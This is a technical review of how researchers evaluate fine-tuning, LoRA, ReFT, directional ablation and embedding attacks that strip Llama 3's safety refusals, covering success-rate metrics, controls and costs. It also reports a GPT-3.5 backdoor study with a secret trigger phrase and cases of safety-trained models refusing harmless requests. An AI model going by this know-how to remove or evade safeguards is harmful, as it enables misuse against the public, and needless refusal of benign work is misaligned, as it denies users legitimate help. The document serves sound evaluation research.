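# Evaluating fine-tuning and activation-based attacks on the safety training of Llama 3

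## Llama 3, its safety training and what an evaluation must show

Llama 3 is a family of large language models that the American company Meta released during 2024. Such models are programs that generate text in small pieces called tokens. Llama 3 is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters, run the models and alter them. Meta also trained the conversational versions to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. These two decisions conflict, because anyone who has the parameters can train or edit the refusals away. Within months, researchers began publishing methods for doing this. They reported a success rate for each method, but often used the term "success rate" for different measurements.

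### The releases

Meta (2024) announced the first Llama 3 models on 18 April, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters ("8B" and "70B"). Each size came as a pretrained model, which continues whatever text it receives, and as an "Instruct" model, which Meta trained further to hold a conversation and to refuse harmful requests. Meta was still training a much larger model and said it would decide whether and how to release it after safety evaluations. It published that model in July as Llama 3.1 405B (*Introducing Llama 3.1*, 2024). With *Llama 3.2* (2024), Meta added small text models for phones and two models that accept images. The last of the series is a single text model, which Meta documents in the model card *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct*.

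| Release | Date in 2024 | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 18 April | 8B, 70B |
| Llama 3.1 | 23 July | 8B, 70B, 405B |
| Llama 3.2 | 25 September | 1B, 3B (text); 11B, 90B (text and images) |
| Llama 3.3 | 6 December | 70B, Instruct only |

The name "Llama 3" can mislead anyone comparing results. Meta's main technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), uses it throughout for the 3.1 models, so none of its safety figures describe the April versions. Attack papers from before late July 2024 can only be about the April versions. Meta (2024) built the image models by attaching extra weights to the existing 8B and 70B text models, so a finding about a text model is probably relevant to the image model built on it, though this would need to be tested.

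### How Meta trained the models to refuse

Meta's engineers tracked the violation rate, which measures how often the model's answers break Meta's safety policy, and the false refusal rate, which measures how often it wrongly refuses harmless prompts. They needed both because, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* points out, a model that refuses everything is perfectly safe but useless. The definition of a violation is a matter of convention. For the previous generation, in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta counted a safety rating of 1 or 2 as a violation, with 1 meaning a severe violation.

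The training had two main stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each example pairs a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, and training raises the odds of the better one. Meta included safety examples in both stages, alongside ordinary helpful ones. Some were adversarial prompts with safe answers. Others were what Meta calls borderline prompts, which closely resemble the adversarial ones but deserve a helpful answer, and were included to teach the model to tell the two apart. Vendors supplied most of the human-written data, and Meta generated additional data by machine. Meta found that the quality of the examples mattered more than their number. The 8B models needed a larger share of safety examples than the 70B models to reach comparable safety. Because the two sizes were trained on different mixes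 of data, a result on one may not hold for the other.

Safety training can easily make a model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), researchers tuned Llama 3.1 8B on safety sets of growing size and then gave it harmless prompts that sound dangerous. When the training answers were bare refusals, the model's compliance with the harmless prompts in one test set fell from 48% after 256 examples to 16% after 2,048. Its compliance with harmful prompts was 3% or less throughout, so the extra data made it little safer. When the training answers gave only the reason for declining, compliance with the same harmless prompts stayed between 71% and 75% for sets of up to 1,024 examples. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) includes a case of one of Meta's own released models, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, refusing a benign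 request. This matters for attacks because many people have an innocent reason to want fewer refusals, and an evaluation that uses only harmful prompts will miss how a modification changed the model's responses to harmless ones.

Meta reports competitive violation rates and low false refusal rates for Llama 3, but it measured them on internal benchmarks and acknowledges that outsiders cannot reproduce the numbers. More importantly, its red team (the staff who attack a model to find weaknesses) concentrated on attacks through the prompt. The results describe the model as Meta released it, so they do not show how reliably it would still refuse harmful requests after someone changed its weights.

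### Weights, activations and where the refusals live

Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training sets and that then stay fixed while the model runs. Activations are the numbers the model computes on the way from a prompt to an answer, and they differ with every prompt. Llama 3 is a transformer, the standard design for language models, and a transformer keeps one running vector of activations for each token. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads it, computes something, and adds the result back:

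$$h^{l+1} = h^{l} + f_l(h^{l})$$

Here $h^{l}$ is the vector entering layer $l$, and $f_l$ is what that layer computes, including information it uses from earlier tokens. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, a signal from an early layer can reach the last layer and influence the answer.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a new and usually much smaller set of examples. Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, writes it as

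$$W_{\mathrm{FT}} = W_0 + \Delta W$$

where $W_0$ is the original set of weights and $\Delta W$ is the change that training finds. Meta's safety fine-tuning was itself a change of this kind. Nothing in the mathematics prevents a later change from cancelling it. There is no separate refusal module with a lock on it, either, just the same weights that handle grammar and arithmetic, nudged so that certain prompts lead to "I can't help with that". Tampering means changing those weights, or changing the activations while the model runs. A clever prompt also produces different activations, of course, but it does so through the model's ordinary computation, and so it does not count as tampering.

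A company that hosts a model can also run a filter on its server, a second program that checks what users send and what the model returns. Users may find wording that gets past the filter, but they cannot retrain it or switch it off. Meta publishes such a filter, Llama Guard 3, which is a Llama 3 8B model fine-tuned to classify unsafe text. In Meta's English tests, running it on both prompts and answers cut the 405B model's violations by 86% but roughly doubled its false refusals. Meta writes that Llama 3.3 is "not designed to be deployed in isolation", but anyone who runs Llama 3 on their own computer can ignore this advice and leave the filter out.

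Meta's April 2024 licence for Llama 3 let users modify the models, subject to a list of prohibited uses. By December, the list for Llama 3.3 also prohibited removing safety measures. That clause may matter legally, but it does not technically prevent users from removing them.

### The attacker

An evaluation needs a defined attacker. The attacker here has the complete weights, can read and change every activation, and can retrain the model at will. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make the same worst-case assumption about access in *TAMPERBENCH*, a benchmark for comparing tampering attacks. They also explain that few defences apply because techniques that guard the fine-tuning process, or repair a model afterwards, need a provider who controls that process, and no provider controls it once others have downloaded the weights.

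Volkov, who compared three methods on Llama 3, put the computing cost of a standard fine-tuning attack at under 50 cents for the 8B model and under $2.50 for the 70B. Those prices exclude the work of assembling the training data and the expertise required. Fine-tuning this cheaply can bring out what a model already knows, but it probably can't teach a model much dangerous knowledge that it lacks. People can also misuse a model that someone else has modified. By Volkov's count, a high-quality modified version of Llama 3 70B was public 20 days after the original, and the people who downloaded it needed no skill in tampering.

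The attacker also wants a model that still works. When Hossain and colleagues let their search maximise harmfulness alone, one version of Qwen3-8B, a model from another developer, scored as very harmful, but its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style test, fell from 59% to 18%. An attacker would have little use for that model, so the researchers count an attack as successful only if it increases compliance with unsafe prompts and mostly preserves general ability. In their main experiments, they allow a relative drop of at most 10% on MMLU-Pro.

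Llama 3 can also lose its safeguards without an attacker. For example, a developer who fine-tunes it on customer-service transcripts can make it more willing to answer harmful prompts. Hossain and colleagues call this accidental tampering and distinguish it from malicious tampering by intent, since the developer wants a better product and the loss of safety is a side effect. The weights don't reveal intent, so the evaluator has to specify it through the choice of training data. The remedies also differ, because a careful developer can test for the damage and repair it, whereas an attacker wants the damage.

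### Attack success rate

The usual headline number is the attack success rate (ASR). Take a set of $N$ test prompts, where each prompt $p_i$ comes with a description $b_i$ of the forbidden behaviour it asks for. Run every prompt through the model, and let a judge compare each answer with its description and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The judge may be a simple rule, a classifier, another language model or a person. In Volkov's notation, with $\mathrm{clf}$ for the judge,

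$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{clf}\big(\mathrm{LLM}(p_i),\, b_i\big)$$

Suppose the test has ten prompts. The unmodified model refuses nine and complies with one, so its ASR is 10%. After tampering, the model refuses one prompt, gives an off-topic answer to another, and gives eight answers that the judge marks as harmful compliance, so its ASR is 80%.

Some papers report an attack refusal rate, defined as 1 − ASR, which here would be 20%. The model refused only one of the ten prompts, but the formula also counts the off-topic answer as a refusal. If a person read the eight "successes" and found that three were gibberish, only five usable answers would remain. Volkov warns that a model with a high ASR may be producing nonsense, because ASR measures whether the model tried to reply, not how good the reply was.

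Ten prompts are also far too few. With eight successes in ten, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94%, while the same rate on 400 prompts would give roughly 76% to 84%. These intervals account only for sampling error, not for poor prompts or a biased judge.

### Three claims that get run together

"We removed the safety training" can mean that the model no longer refuses, that it now gives competent help with harmful tasks, or that the world is more dangerous as a result. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence, and papers easily move from one to another.

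Comparing a model's responses to the same harmful prompts before and after an attack, with the same judge and settings, is enough to show that it no longer refuses. Adding harmless borderline prompts shows whether the attack removed refusals in general. These tests are easy to run, and the evidence that such attacks remove Llama 3's refusals is strong.

Showing that a model gives competent harmful help takes more work than showing that it no longer refuses, because an answer can fail to refuse and still be worthless. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) includes an answer from a fine-tuned Llama model that collapses partway through into stray markup but is still labelled "Unsafe". One response is to grade answers more finely. The StrongREJECT score, which Hossain and colleagues use, runs from 0 to 1 and rises with how compliant, specific and convincing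 an answer is. But a convincing answer may still be wrong, and in chemistry or biology it takes an expert to notice. Evaluations also need to measure utility, meaning performance on ordinary tasks before and after the change. Good utility shows that the attack did not badly damage the model's general ability, but not that the model was ever good at the harmful task. When *Badllama 3* appeared, Volkov had benchmark scores for refusal and general ability, but he said only that the harmful answers "look reasonably good to the naked eye" and promised a proper measurement of their quality later.

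Testing whether a model puts the world at greater risk requires an uplift study, in which people attempt a task with and without the model. Prompting the model alone cannot show whether it helps people do something harmful better than they could with what is already available to them. Meta ran two uplift studies for the 3.1 generation. In the cybersecurity study, 62 Meta volunteers, half of them experts, attempted one hacking challenge with only internet access and then a similar one with Llama 3 405B as well. In the chemical and biological study, teams of two spent six hours writing fictitious attack plans, some with only the internet and some with Llama 3 too, and specialists scored the plans. Neither study found a significant gain from the model, and Meta concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of adding to the chemical and biological threat.

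These experiments are better evidence on this question than any ASR. But Meta did not state whether the participants' model still refused. If it did, the studies measured the uplift from a model that kept declining to help, which a determined attacker would not use. In the cybersecurity study, everyone did the internet-only challenge first, so practice should have helped them in the second round. That makes the lack of improvement slightly more convincing, but with only 62 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect.

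Risk also depends on what other models are available. According to Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page, the model ranked 2nd of the 67 models Epoch tracked at its release and now ranks 169th of 248, so an attacker today has many stronger models to choose from. A tampered Llama 3 is now mostly of interest for showing how well the attacks and measurements work, and much less as a threat in itself.

### Controls

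A tampered model's ASR of 85% means little unless the reader knows what the ASR would have been without the tampering. That baseline can be defined in several ways.

An evaluation must first test the unmodified model, because scores after tampering can be badly misleading without that baseline. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the Instruct version of Mistral 7B reached a StrongREJECT score of 0.90 after tampering, among the highest they recorded. It had already scored 0.64 before tampering, so the attack had less effect than the final score suggests. A low starting score does not prove that a safeguard works. The base version started at only 0.31, probably because it was bad at following instructions, including harmful ones.

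Then the evaluator should run the unmodified model again without a system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer places ahead of the conversation. System prompts often include a reminder to be safe. If the original model runs with such a reminder and the tampered one runs without it, some of the difference between them comes from text that any user could have deleted. The evaluator can avoid this with little extra work by testing both models with and without the system prompt and keeping the rest of the prompt format identical.

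A prompt-only attack on the unmodified model shows what an attacker could achieve without changing the weights. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reports this test for Llama 2. The original models refused almost every harmful prompt when asked plainly, but only between 35% and 55% when the prompts used a known jailbreak (a wording that gets around refusals). With the same jailbreak, the fine-tuned 7B and 70B models refused none. Fine-tuning therefore removed the refusals that remained under the jailbreak, but this added effect was about half the size that a comparison with plain prompts would suggest, and a stronger jailbreak would have made it smaller still.

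People are most likely to skip the harmless fine-tuning control, which trains the same model in the same way on harmless data. Any training disturbs a model, so some of the lost refusals may come from training itself rather than from harmful content. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, Hossain and colleagues found an average StrongREJECT score of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 across the malicious attacks, so most of the score after an attack seems to be due to the attack itself. The 0.35 probably overstates the damage an ordinary developer would do, because the study searched over training settings for both harmless and harmful data and kept the most harmful result that stayed within the utility limit.

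## Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters

Training a large model takes much more memory than running it. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of a model with 65 billion parameters takes more than 780 GB of memory on graphics processors (GPUs). The weights fill only about 130 GB of that. Most of the rest holds data that the training program stores for every weight it may change: a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the next adjustment, and running averages of earlier gradients.

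Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this bookkeeping by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small addition to them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) designed the method, described in *LoRA*, to let a company adapt one large model to many tasks at low cost. Training only a small addition also lowers the cost of removing a model's refusals.

### How LoRA changes one matrix

Most of a transformer's weights sit in large matrices. A matrix $W$ takes in a vector $x$ and produces $Wx$. Full fine-tuning would add to $W$ a change with as many entries as $W$ itself. LoRA instead requires the change to be the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$:

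$$h = Wx + BAx$$

Suppose $W$ has 4096 rows and 4096 columns. With a rank of 16, $A$ has 16 rows and 4096 columns, and $B$ has 4096 rows and 16 columns. $A$ reduces the 4096 numbers in $x$ to 16, the rank, and $B$ maps those 16 back to 4096. The addition can therefore change the output in at most 16 independent directions, whatever the input.

Before training, the program fills $A$ with random numbers and $B$ with zeros. Their product $BA$ is then zero, so the model starts out behaving exactly like the original. For each batch of examples, the program measures how badly the model predicts the desired answers, passes the gradients back through the frozen $W$, and adjusts only $A$ and $B$. After training, the user can either add $BA$ to $W$, which gives a model of the original size and speed, or keep $A$ and $B$ in a separate file called an adapter.

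The saving is easy to work out. In general, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out, LoRA trains $r(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$ numbers for a matrix that holds $n_{\text{in}} \times n_{\text{out}}$. Here that gives:

$$4096 \times 4096 = 16{,}777{,}216 \qquad\qquad 16 \times (4096 + 4096) = 131{,}072$$

LoRA therefore trains 0.78% as many numbers as full fine-tuning would for this matrix. Doubling the rank doubles this percentage, and leaving some of the model's matrices without an adapter lowers the percentage for the whole model.

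Such a narrow change is not guaranteed to be enough, but Hu and colleagues hypothesised that the changes a model needs for a new task have a low "intrinsic rank", and their experiments on ordinary tasks supported this. For GPT-3, whose matrices are up to three times as wide as the one above, a rank of one or two could be enough. Their adapter for that model took up 35 MB, against 350 GB for the full set of weights. Memory use during training fell by a much smaller factor, from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, because the frozen weights still had to be in memory to process each example.

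### What quantization adds

QLoRA shrinks the frozen weights by quantizing them, which means storing them at lower precision, normally 4 bits per weight instead of 16. It splits the weights into small blocks and divides each block by its largest absolute value, so that every weight lies between −1 and 1. It then rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 fixed levels, the most that 4 bits can represent. Dettmers and colleagues spaced the levels to suit the bell-shaped distribution that trained weights usually have. They also compressed the divisors, which saves about 3 GB on a 65-billion-parameter model.

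The program converts the stored weights back to 16 bits whenever a calculation needs them, and it keeps $A$ and $B$ at 16 bits. This method cut the memory needed to fine-tune the 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB, which fits on a single professional GPU. Converting back does not recover the precision lost in rounding, but in the researchers' tests the fine-tuned models performed as well as models fine-tuned at full 16-bit precision. An evaluator should still quantize the unmodified model in the same way before comparing it with the attacked model, or the comparison will mix the effect of rounding with the effect of the attack.

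### From Llama 2 to Llama 3

The best-known early demonstration against a large Llama model is *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023). Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used quantized LoRA on one GPU and spent less than $200, including generating the training data. On AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions, the modified 70B model refused 5. On RefusalBench, which the researchers wrote, it refused 5 of 783 questions (0.6%), while the original refused 744 (95%). Its scores on two general benchmarks each rose by one percentage point, so it had not visibly lost ability.

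They counted refusals on AdvBench by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot fulfill your request". On RefusalBench, a person also read every answer from the modified model. Neither method measures the quality of the answers.

Later work on Llama 3 mainly made the attack faster. Volkov reported that QLoRA training on one GPU took 5 minutes for the 8B model and 45 minutes for the 70B. The adapter was under 100 MB, which makes it far easier to share than a whole modified model. Hossain and colleagues found the 70B no harder to tamper with than the 8B.

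### Why so little training is enough

Removing Llama 3's refusals takes far less effort than Meta put into teaching them. The usual explanation is that the model had already acquired its knowledge, including the harmful parts, in pretraining, and safety training mainly changed whether it uses that knowledge when asked.

The small number of examples needed fits this explanation. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on small sets of harmful questions and answers, then tested it on 330 different harmful instructions in 11 categories. The harmfulness rate, the share of answers to which GPT-4 gave the worst of five grades, rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after 10 examples, 80.3% after 50 and 80.0% after 100. Ten examples can't contain the knowledge needed to answer hundreds of unrelated questions, so most of it must have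 been in the model beforehand. The lack of any increase between 50 and 100 examples also looks more like a change in the model's willingness to answer than like the learning of a subject.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more specific mechanism, that safety training acts largely on the first few tokens of an answer. On the same 330 instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Forcing the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has had no safety training, to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its harmfulness rate from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model could evidently already continue a refusal, because pretraining text contains many of them, so safety training needed only to make the opening more likely.

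Safety training can look effective even if it only makes a model less likely to begin a harmful answer. Suppose a base model begins a certain harmful answer with probability 0.5 and, once it has begun, completes it with probability 0.9, so the full answer has a probability of 0.45. Training that reduces only the first probability, to 0.001, lowers the total to 0.0009. The model would then pass almost any test that consists of asking the question, but it would still complete the answer with probability 0.9 once it had begun. In an experiment with the safety-trained Llama 2 model, it went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when given the first 40.

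Fine-tuning gets past the opening by a different route. It minimises a loss that adds up over the tokens of the desired answer:

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to that token, given the tokens before it. A safety-trained model gives the opening tokens of a harmful answer a very low probability, so they produce the largest losses and gradients. Training therefore changes their probabilities first. In an experiment by Qi, Panda and colleagues with 100 harmful examples, the ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

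Their most convincing evidence is an intervention in which they changed the training objective so that it strongly constrained shifts in the first five tokens and only weakly constrained later ones. Training on the same kind of harmful data then raised the ASR to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under the standard objective. Models trained with the constraint on harmless tasks did nearly as well at those tasks as models trained without it, so the constraint did not simply stop the model from learning. An attacker who has the weights would leave the constraint out.

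### Where this account falls short

These experiments used Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, not Llama 3, and how far into an answer safety training has an effect seems to depend on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO, the preference method that Meta also used for Llama 3, with a version that presents the training examples in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 almost three times as strongly as standard DPO (9.0 against 3.3 on the paper's scale). Standard DPO also had some effect at those positions, so the claim that safety training affects only the first few tokens is too strong as a general rule.

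Making the training deeper does not solve the problem, which is a greater difficulty for the first-token account. Qi, Panda and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. With five tokens supplied, the ASR fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. But fine-tuning on harmful data could still break the deepened model, though often with a lower ASR than before. If refusals were easy to train away only because they are shallow, this model should have resisted much better.

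Other work separates recognising harm from acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, inserted it partway through an answer, and examined the model's activations at that point. The later the marker appeared, the more clearly the activations distinguished harmful from harmless content. A model can apparently represent that its answer is harmful while continuing to write it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) accordingly places the failure in a routing mechanism on the output side of the model, which fine-tuning disrupts, and argues that this explains both why refusals disappear so easily and why they are recoverable. This is compatible with the general claim that safety training changes how a model uses its knowledge and not the knowledge itself, but it suggests that the first tokens are where the damage shows up rather than its full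 cause.

### Losing safeguards by accident

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. In the preprint of their paper, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, on Alpaca, a widely used set of harmless instructions and answers. After one pass through the data, 31.8% of the model's answers to harmful test prompts received the worst grade for harmfulness. The rate for the original model was 1.8%, though this was measured in an experiment with a different system prompt. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker categories, so a developer who checks only a few kinds of request could easily miss the damage.

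How much a model loses depends heavily on the model and the task. Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned two models on three harmless datasets and measured the ASR on the same 330 harmful instructions, averaging over three runs:

| Training data | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 2.0% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 2.8% |
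| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% |

Llama 2 lost much of its safety after learning to summarise conversations, while Gemma lost almost nothing from the same data, so a developer can't infer from one model's result that another will be fine. Nor can the mathematics row be safely applied to Llama 3. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports "substantial safety degradation" in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after ordinary LoRA training on the same mathematics dataset, though less than harmful data caused. *RefusalGuard* proposes a defence and uses plain LoRA as the baseline, so there was little reason to look for gentler training settings. Still, the finding agrees in direction with the increase that Hossain and colleagues measured for Llama 3 8B after harmless fine-tuning.

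Qi, Zeng and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why harmless data weakens safety training. The model may forget that training as its weights change, or training it to be more helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. It is also plausible, on the first-token account, that harmless examples do damage because they almost always open with a direct answer and so don't train the model to open with a refusal. When a model was fine-tuned on conversation summaries, keeping its first tokens close to the original model's limited the ASR to 3.2%, with a small loss in the quality of the summaries. The format of the data may also matter. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites earlier work in which examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats did the most harm.

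Ordinary developers therefore can't rely on the original model's safety. Qi, Zeng and colleagues say that a company building a tutor for schoolchildren, for example, should test and invest in safety as though it were starting from scratch. Mixing refusals into the training data helps somewhat. Adding 250 such examples to Alpaca lowered the harmfulness rate of the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo from 31.8% to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 did no better, at 22.1%. Training settings also matter, since larger and noisier updates generally reduce safety more.

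Developers who build on a closed model have the same problem. The research institute Stanford HAI (2024) notes in a policy brief that when services let customers fine-tune closed models, the risks of those models become closer to those of open ones.

A developer who starts from someone else's fine-tuned model also risks inheriting deliberate tampering. Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when they included a secret phrase. The model's harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the ordinary test prompts and 63.3% with the phrase added. A low harmfulness rate on a standard benchmark is therefore decent evidence against accidental damage, but it can't rule out tampering.

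### What to record about a fine-tuning attack

An ASR for a fine-tuned model describes one training run, so readers need to know what went into it.

The number of trained parameters shows how large a change the attacker allowed. It depends on the rank of the adapters and on which matrices received them. In ordinary fine-tuning tests, Dettmers and colleagues found that the number of adapters affected performance but the rank did not, so an evaluator should report the number of adapters, their rank, and the total number of trained parameters. If the training used quantized weights, the evaluator should also report their precision.

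The number of examples should mean distinct examples, with the number of passes through them given separately. Results at several dataset sizes are much more informative than a result at one. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that 50 examples worked as well as 100 on Llama 2, and that 10 had more than half the effect, which testing only 100 would not have shown. The other training settings matter too. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 harmful examples gave 80.0% in their study and 88.9% in a later one by Qi, Panda and colleagues, which used different settings and a somewhat different measure of harm. A nine-point gap between attack methods tested in two different papers may therefore not be due to the methods at all.

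Compute is best reported as GPU type and hours, since rental prices change. Any price needs a statement of what it covers. The $200 for Llama 2 70B includes generating the training data and Volkov's $2.50 for Llama 3 70B does not, so the eightyfold difference between them is not a like-for-like fall in cost. The cost of an attack also includes unsuccessful runs. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 configurations for each attack on the smaller models, so an attacker without their results might have to pay for many runs to match their best one.

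Overlap between the training data and the test prompts can also distort the results. A model that has trained on a test question may reproduce the answer it saw, which would show memory rather than a general loss of refusal. Qi, Zeng and colleagues checked that their two sets did not overlap. Removing duplicates isn't quite enough, because training and test prompts can differ in wording and still cover the same topics. In their RefusalBench results, Lermen and his co-authors identify one extra category, 103 questions on copyright, as outside the distribution of their training data. Including it raised the refusal rate from 0.6% to 1.9%, which implies about 12 refusals among the copyright questions, or 12%. This suggests that topic overlap matters, but copyright may be a special case, since Volkov notes that all known attacks do poorly on copyright prompts in another benchmark. To measure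 the effect of topic overlap, an evaluator can keep several whole categories out of the training data and report the ASR on them separately.

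## Representation fine-tuning and training against a reference model

Unlike LoRA, representation fine-tuning (ReFT) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small correction to the activations, which the software applies while the model runs. Wu and colleagues (2024) developed it in *ReFT* as a more efficient way to adapt models to ordinary tasks. Other methods train the weights but change the training objective so that it compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, called the reference model. Researchers have tested both approaches as ways to remove refusals, but on Llama 3 there is much less evidence for them than for ordinary fine-tuning.

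### A learned correction to the activations

ReFT grew out of interpretability research, which studies what a model's activations represent. To test whether some part of the activations carries a concept, researchers run the model on one input, swap in that part of the activations from a different input, and see whether the answer changes. ReFT puts learned values where the borrowed ones would go. In its main version, LoReFT, an activation vector $h$ becomes

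$$\Phi(h) = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

Here $h$ is the $d$-dimensional residual-stream vector for one token after one layer. $R$ is an $r \times d$ matrix whose rows are perpendicular unit vectors, and $Rh$ gives the $r$ coordinates of $h$ along them. $W$ has the same shape as $R$, and $b$ is a vector of $r$ numbers, so $Wh + b$ gives $r$ new coordinates. The bracketed term is the difference between the new and old coordinates, and $R^{\top}$ turns it into a $d$-dimensional vector to add to $h$. Training adjusts only $R$, $W$ and $b$.

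With two dimensions and a rank of one, the whole calculation fits on a few lines. Take $R = (0.6,\ 0.8)$, $W = (0.5,\ 0)$, $b = -4$ and the activation $h = (2,\ 1)$:

$$Rh = 0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$$

$$Wh + b = 0.5 \times 2 - 4 = -3$$

$$\Phi(h) = (2,\ 1) + (-3 - 2)\,(0.6,\ 0.8) = (-1,\ -3)$$

The coordinate along $R$ has moved from 2 to −3, as intended. The coordinate along the perpendicular direction, $(0.8,\ -0.6)$, stays at 1, so the correction changes only the directions in $R$. The size of the change depends on the input. For $h = (4,\ -3)$, the coordinate along $R$ moves from 0 to −2, so the correction adds $(-1.2,\ -1.6)$, compared with $(-3,\ -4)$ in the first case. A steering vector, a simpler tool from earlier work, adds the same vector to every input.

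If $W$ and $b$ are zero, the formula removes the part of $h$ along $R$. When $R$ is a refusal direction, this is directional ablation, which needs no gradient-based training.

At a width of 4096, which is the width of Llama 3 8B, one correction of rank 4 has this many parameters:

$$\underbrace{4 \times 4096}_{R} + \underbrace{4 \times 4096}_{W} + \underbrace{4}_{b} = 32{,}772$$

A rank-4 LoRA adapter on one square matrix of the same width has 32,768 parameters, so a single ReFT correction is no smaller. ReFT saves parameters because it edits the residual stream only once per chosen layer, while people usually attach LoRA adapters to several matrices in every layer. Wu and colleagues report that LoReFT trains 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA.

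The total number of parameters depends on more than the rank, because the edited tokens in a layer can share one correction or have one each. Rank-4 corrections in ten layers come to 327,720 parameters if the tokens share them, and to 1,966,320 if six tokens per layer each have their own. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), which uses rank-4 LoReFT as a baseline for steering model behaviour, gives the count for one correction as $2rn + 1$, where $n$ is the width. The matrices it defines contain $2rn + r$ numbers, which is the same only at rank one. At rank 4 the difference is only three parameters per correction, but an evaluator should count the parameters in the trained file and not rely on a formula.

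### How ReFT differs from LoRA in use

A LoRA adapter changes a matrix that processes every token of the prompt and the answer. Wu and colleagues apply their corrections only to a fixed number of tokens at the start and end of the prompt, and only at chosen layers. The model computes everything else with its original weights. The corrections still affect the answer, because later layers use the corrected vectors and each new token draws on information from the prompt. The extra computation does not grow with the length of the prompt.

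A user can merge a LoRA adapter into the weights, but a ReFT correction that applies to only some tokens has to stay separate. The weight files of a ReFT-modified Llama 3 are therefore identical to Meta's, and comparing them would not reveal the change. An evaluator who loads the weights but forgets the correction is testing the original model. Two ReFT attacks of equal rank can differ a lot if they edit different layers or tokens, so a report should state which layers and tokens each attack edits.

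### How good is the evidence on ReFT and refusals?

Wu and colleagues provide little evidence about representation fine-tuning on Llama 3, and none about safety. They tested ordinary tasks in four areas and claimed state-of-the-art results in commonsense reasoning, instruction-following and language understanding, but not in arithmetic. Meta had released Llama 3 so recently that the researchers had time to run only the commonsense tasks on the 8B model.

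Volkov ran the main test of ReFT against safety training, using a quantized version to train Llama 3 and comparing it with QLoRA and directional ablation. He reports that ReFT and directional ablation each took between a third and a fifth of the computing time QLoRA needed. But he trained on a private dataset, left reproducible evaluations for a later version of the paper, and described his own test of ReFT's effect on general ability as "brittle". The-weakness of that test is the most important limitation, because it leaves some doubt about whether the modified model still works.

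Later work has not filled the gap. The nine attacks in Hossain and colleagues' 2026 benchmark do not include ReFT. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* shows that researchers still treat ReFT as a strong method for changing behaviour in general, but this does not establish whether it removes refusals.

There are two reasons to expect ReFT to work. It minimises the same loss as ordinary fine-tuning, so training should again change the opening of the answer first. It also edits the representations of the prompt's last tokens, immediately before the answer, where most of the effect of safety training lies according to the first-token account. Volkov did not test this inference by varying the edited positions.

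### Perturbed input embeddings

An attacker can also change what enters the first layer without changing the weights. A language model begins by looking up a vector, called an embedding, for each token in the prompt. Someone who types a prompt can only select vectors from the model's table, but someone who runs the model on their own computer can feed in any vector. In a toy model whose table holds $(1,\ 0)$, $(0,\ 1)$ and $(-1,\ 0)$, an attacker could supply $(0.3,\ -0.7)$, which no text would produce. An embedding attack uses gradients to search for vectors that make a harmful answer likely. Hossain and colleagues class this as an attack on the model's representations, not as a prompt attack. This fits the definition of tampering used here, since no wording could have the same effect.

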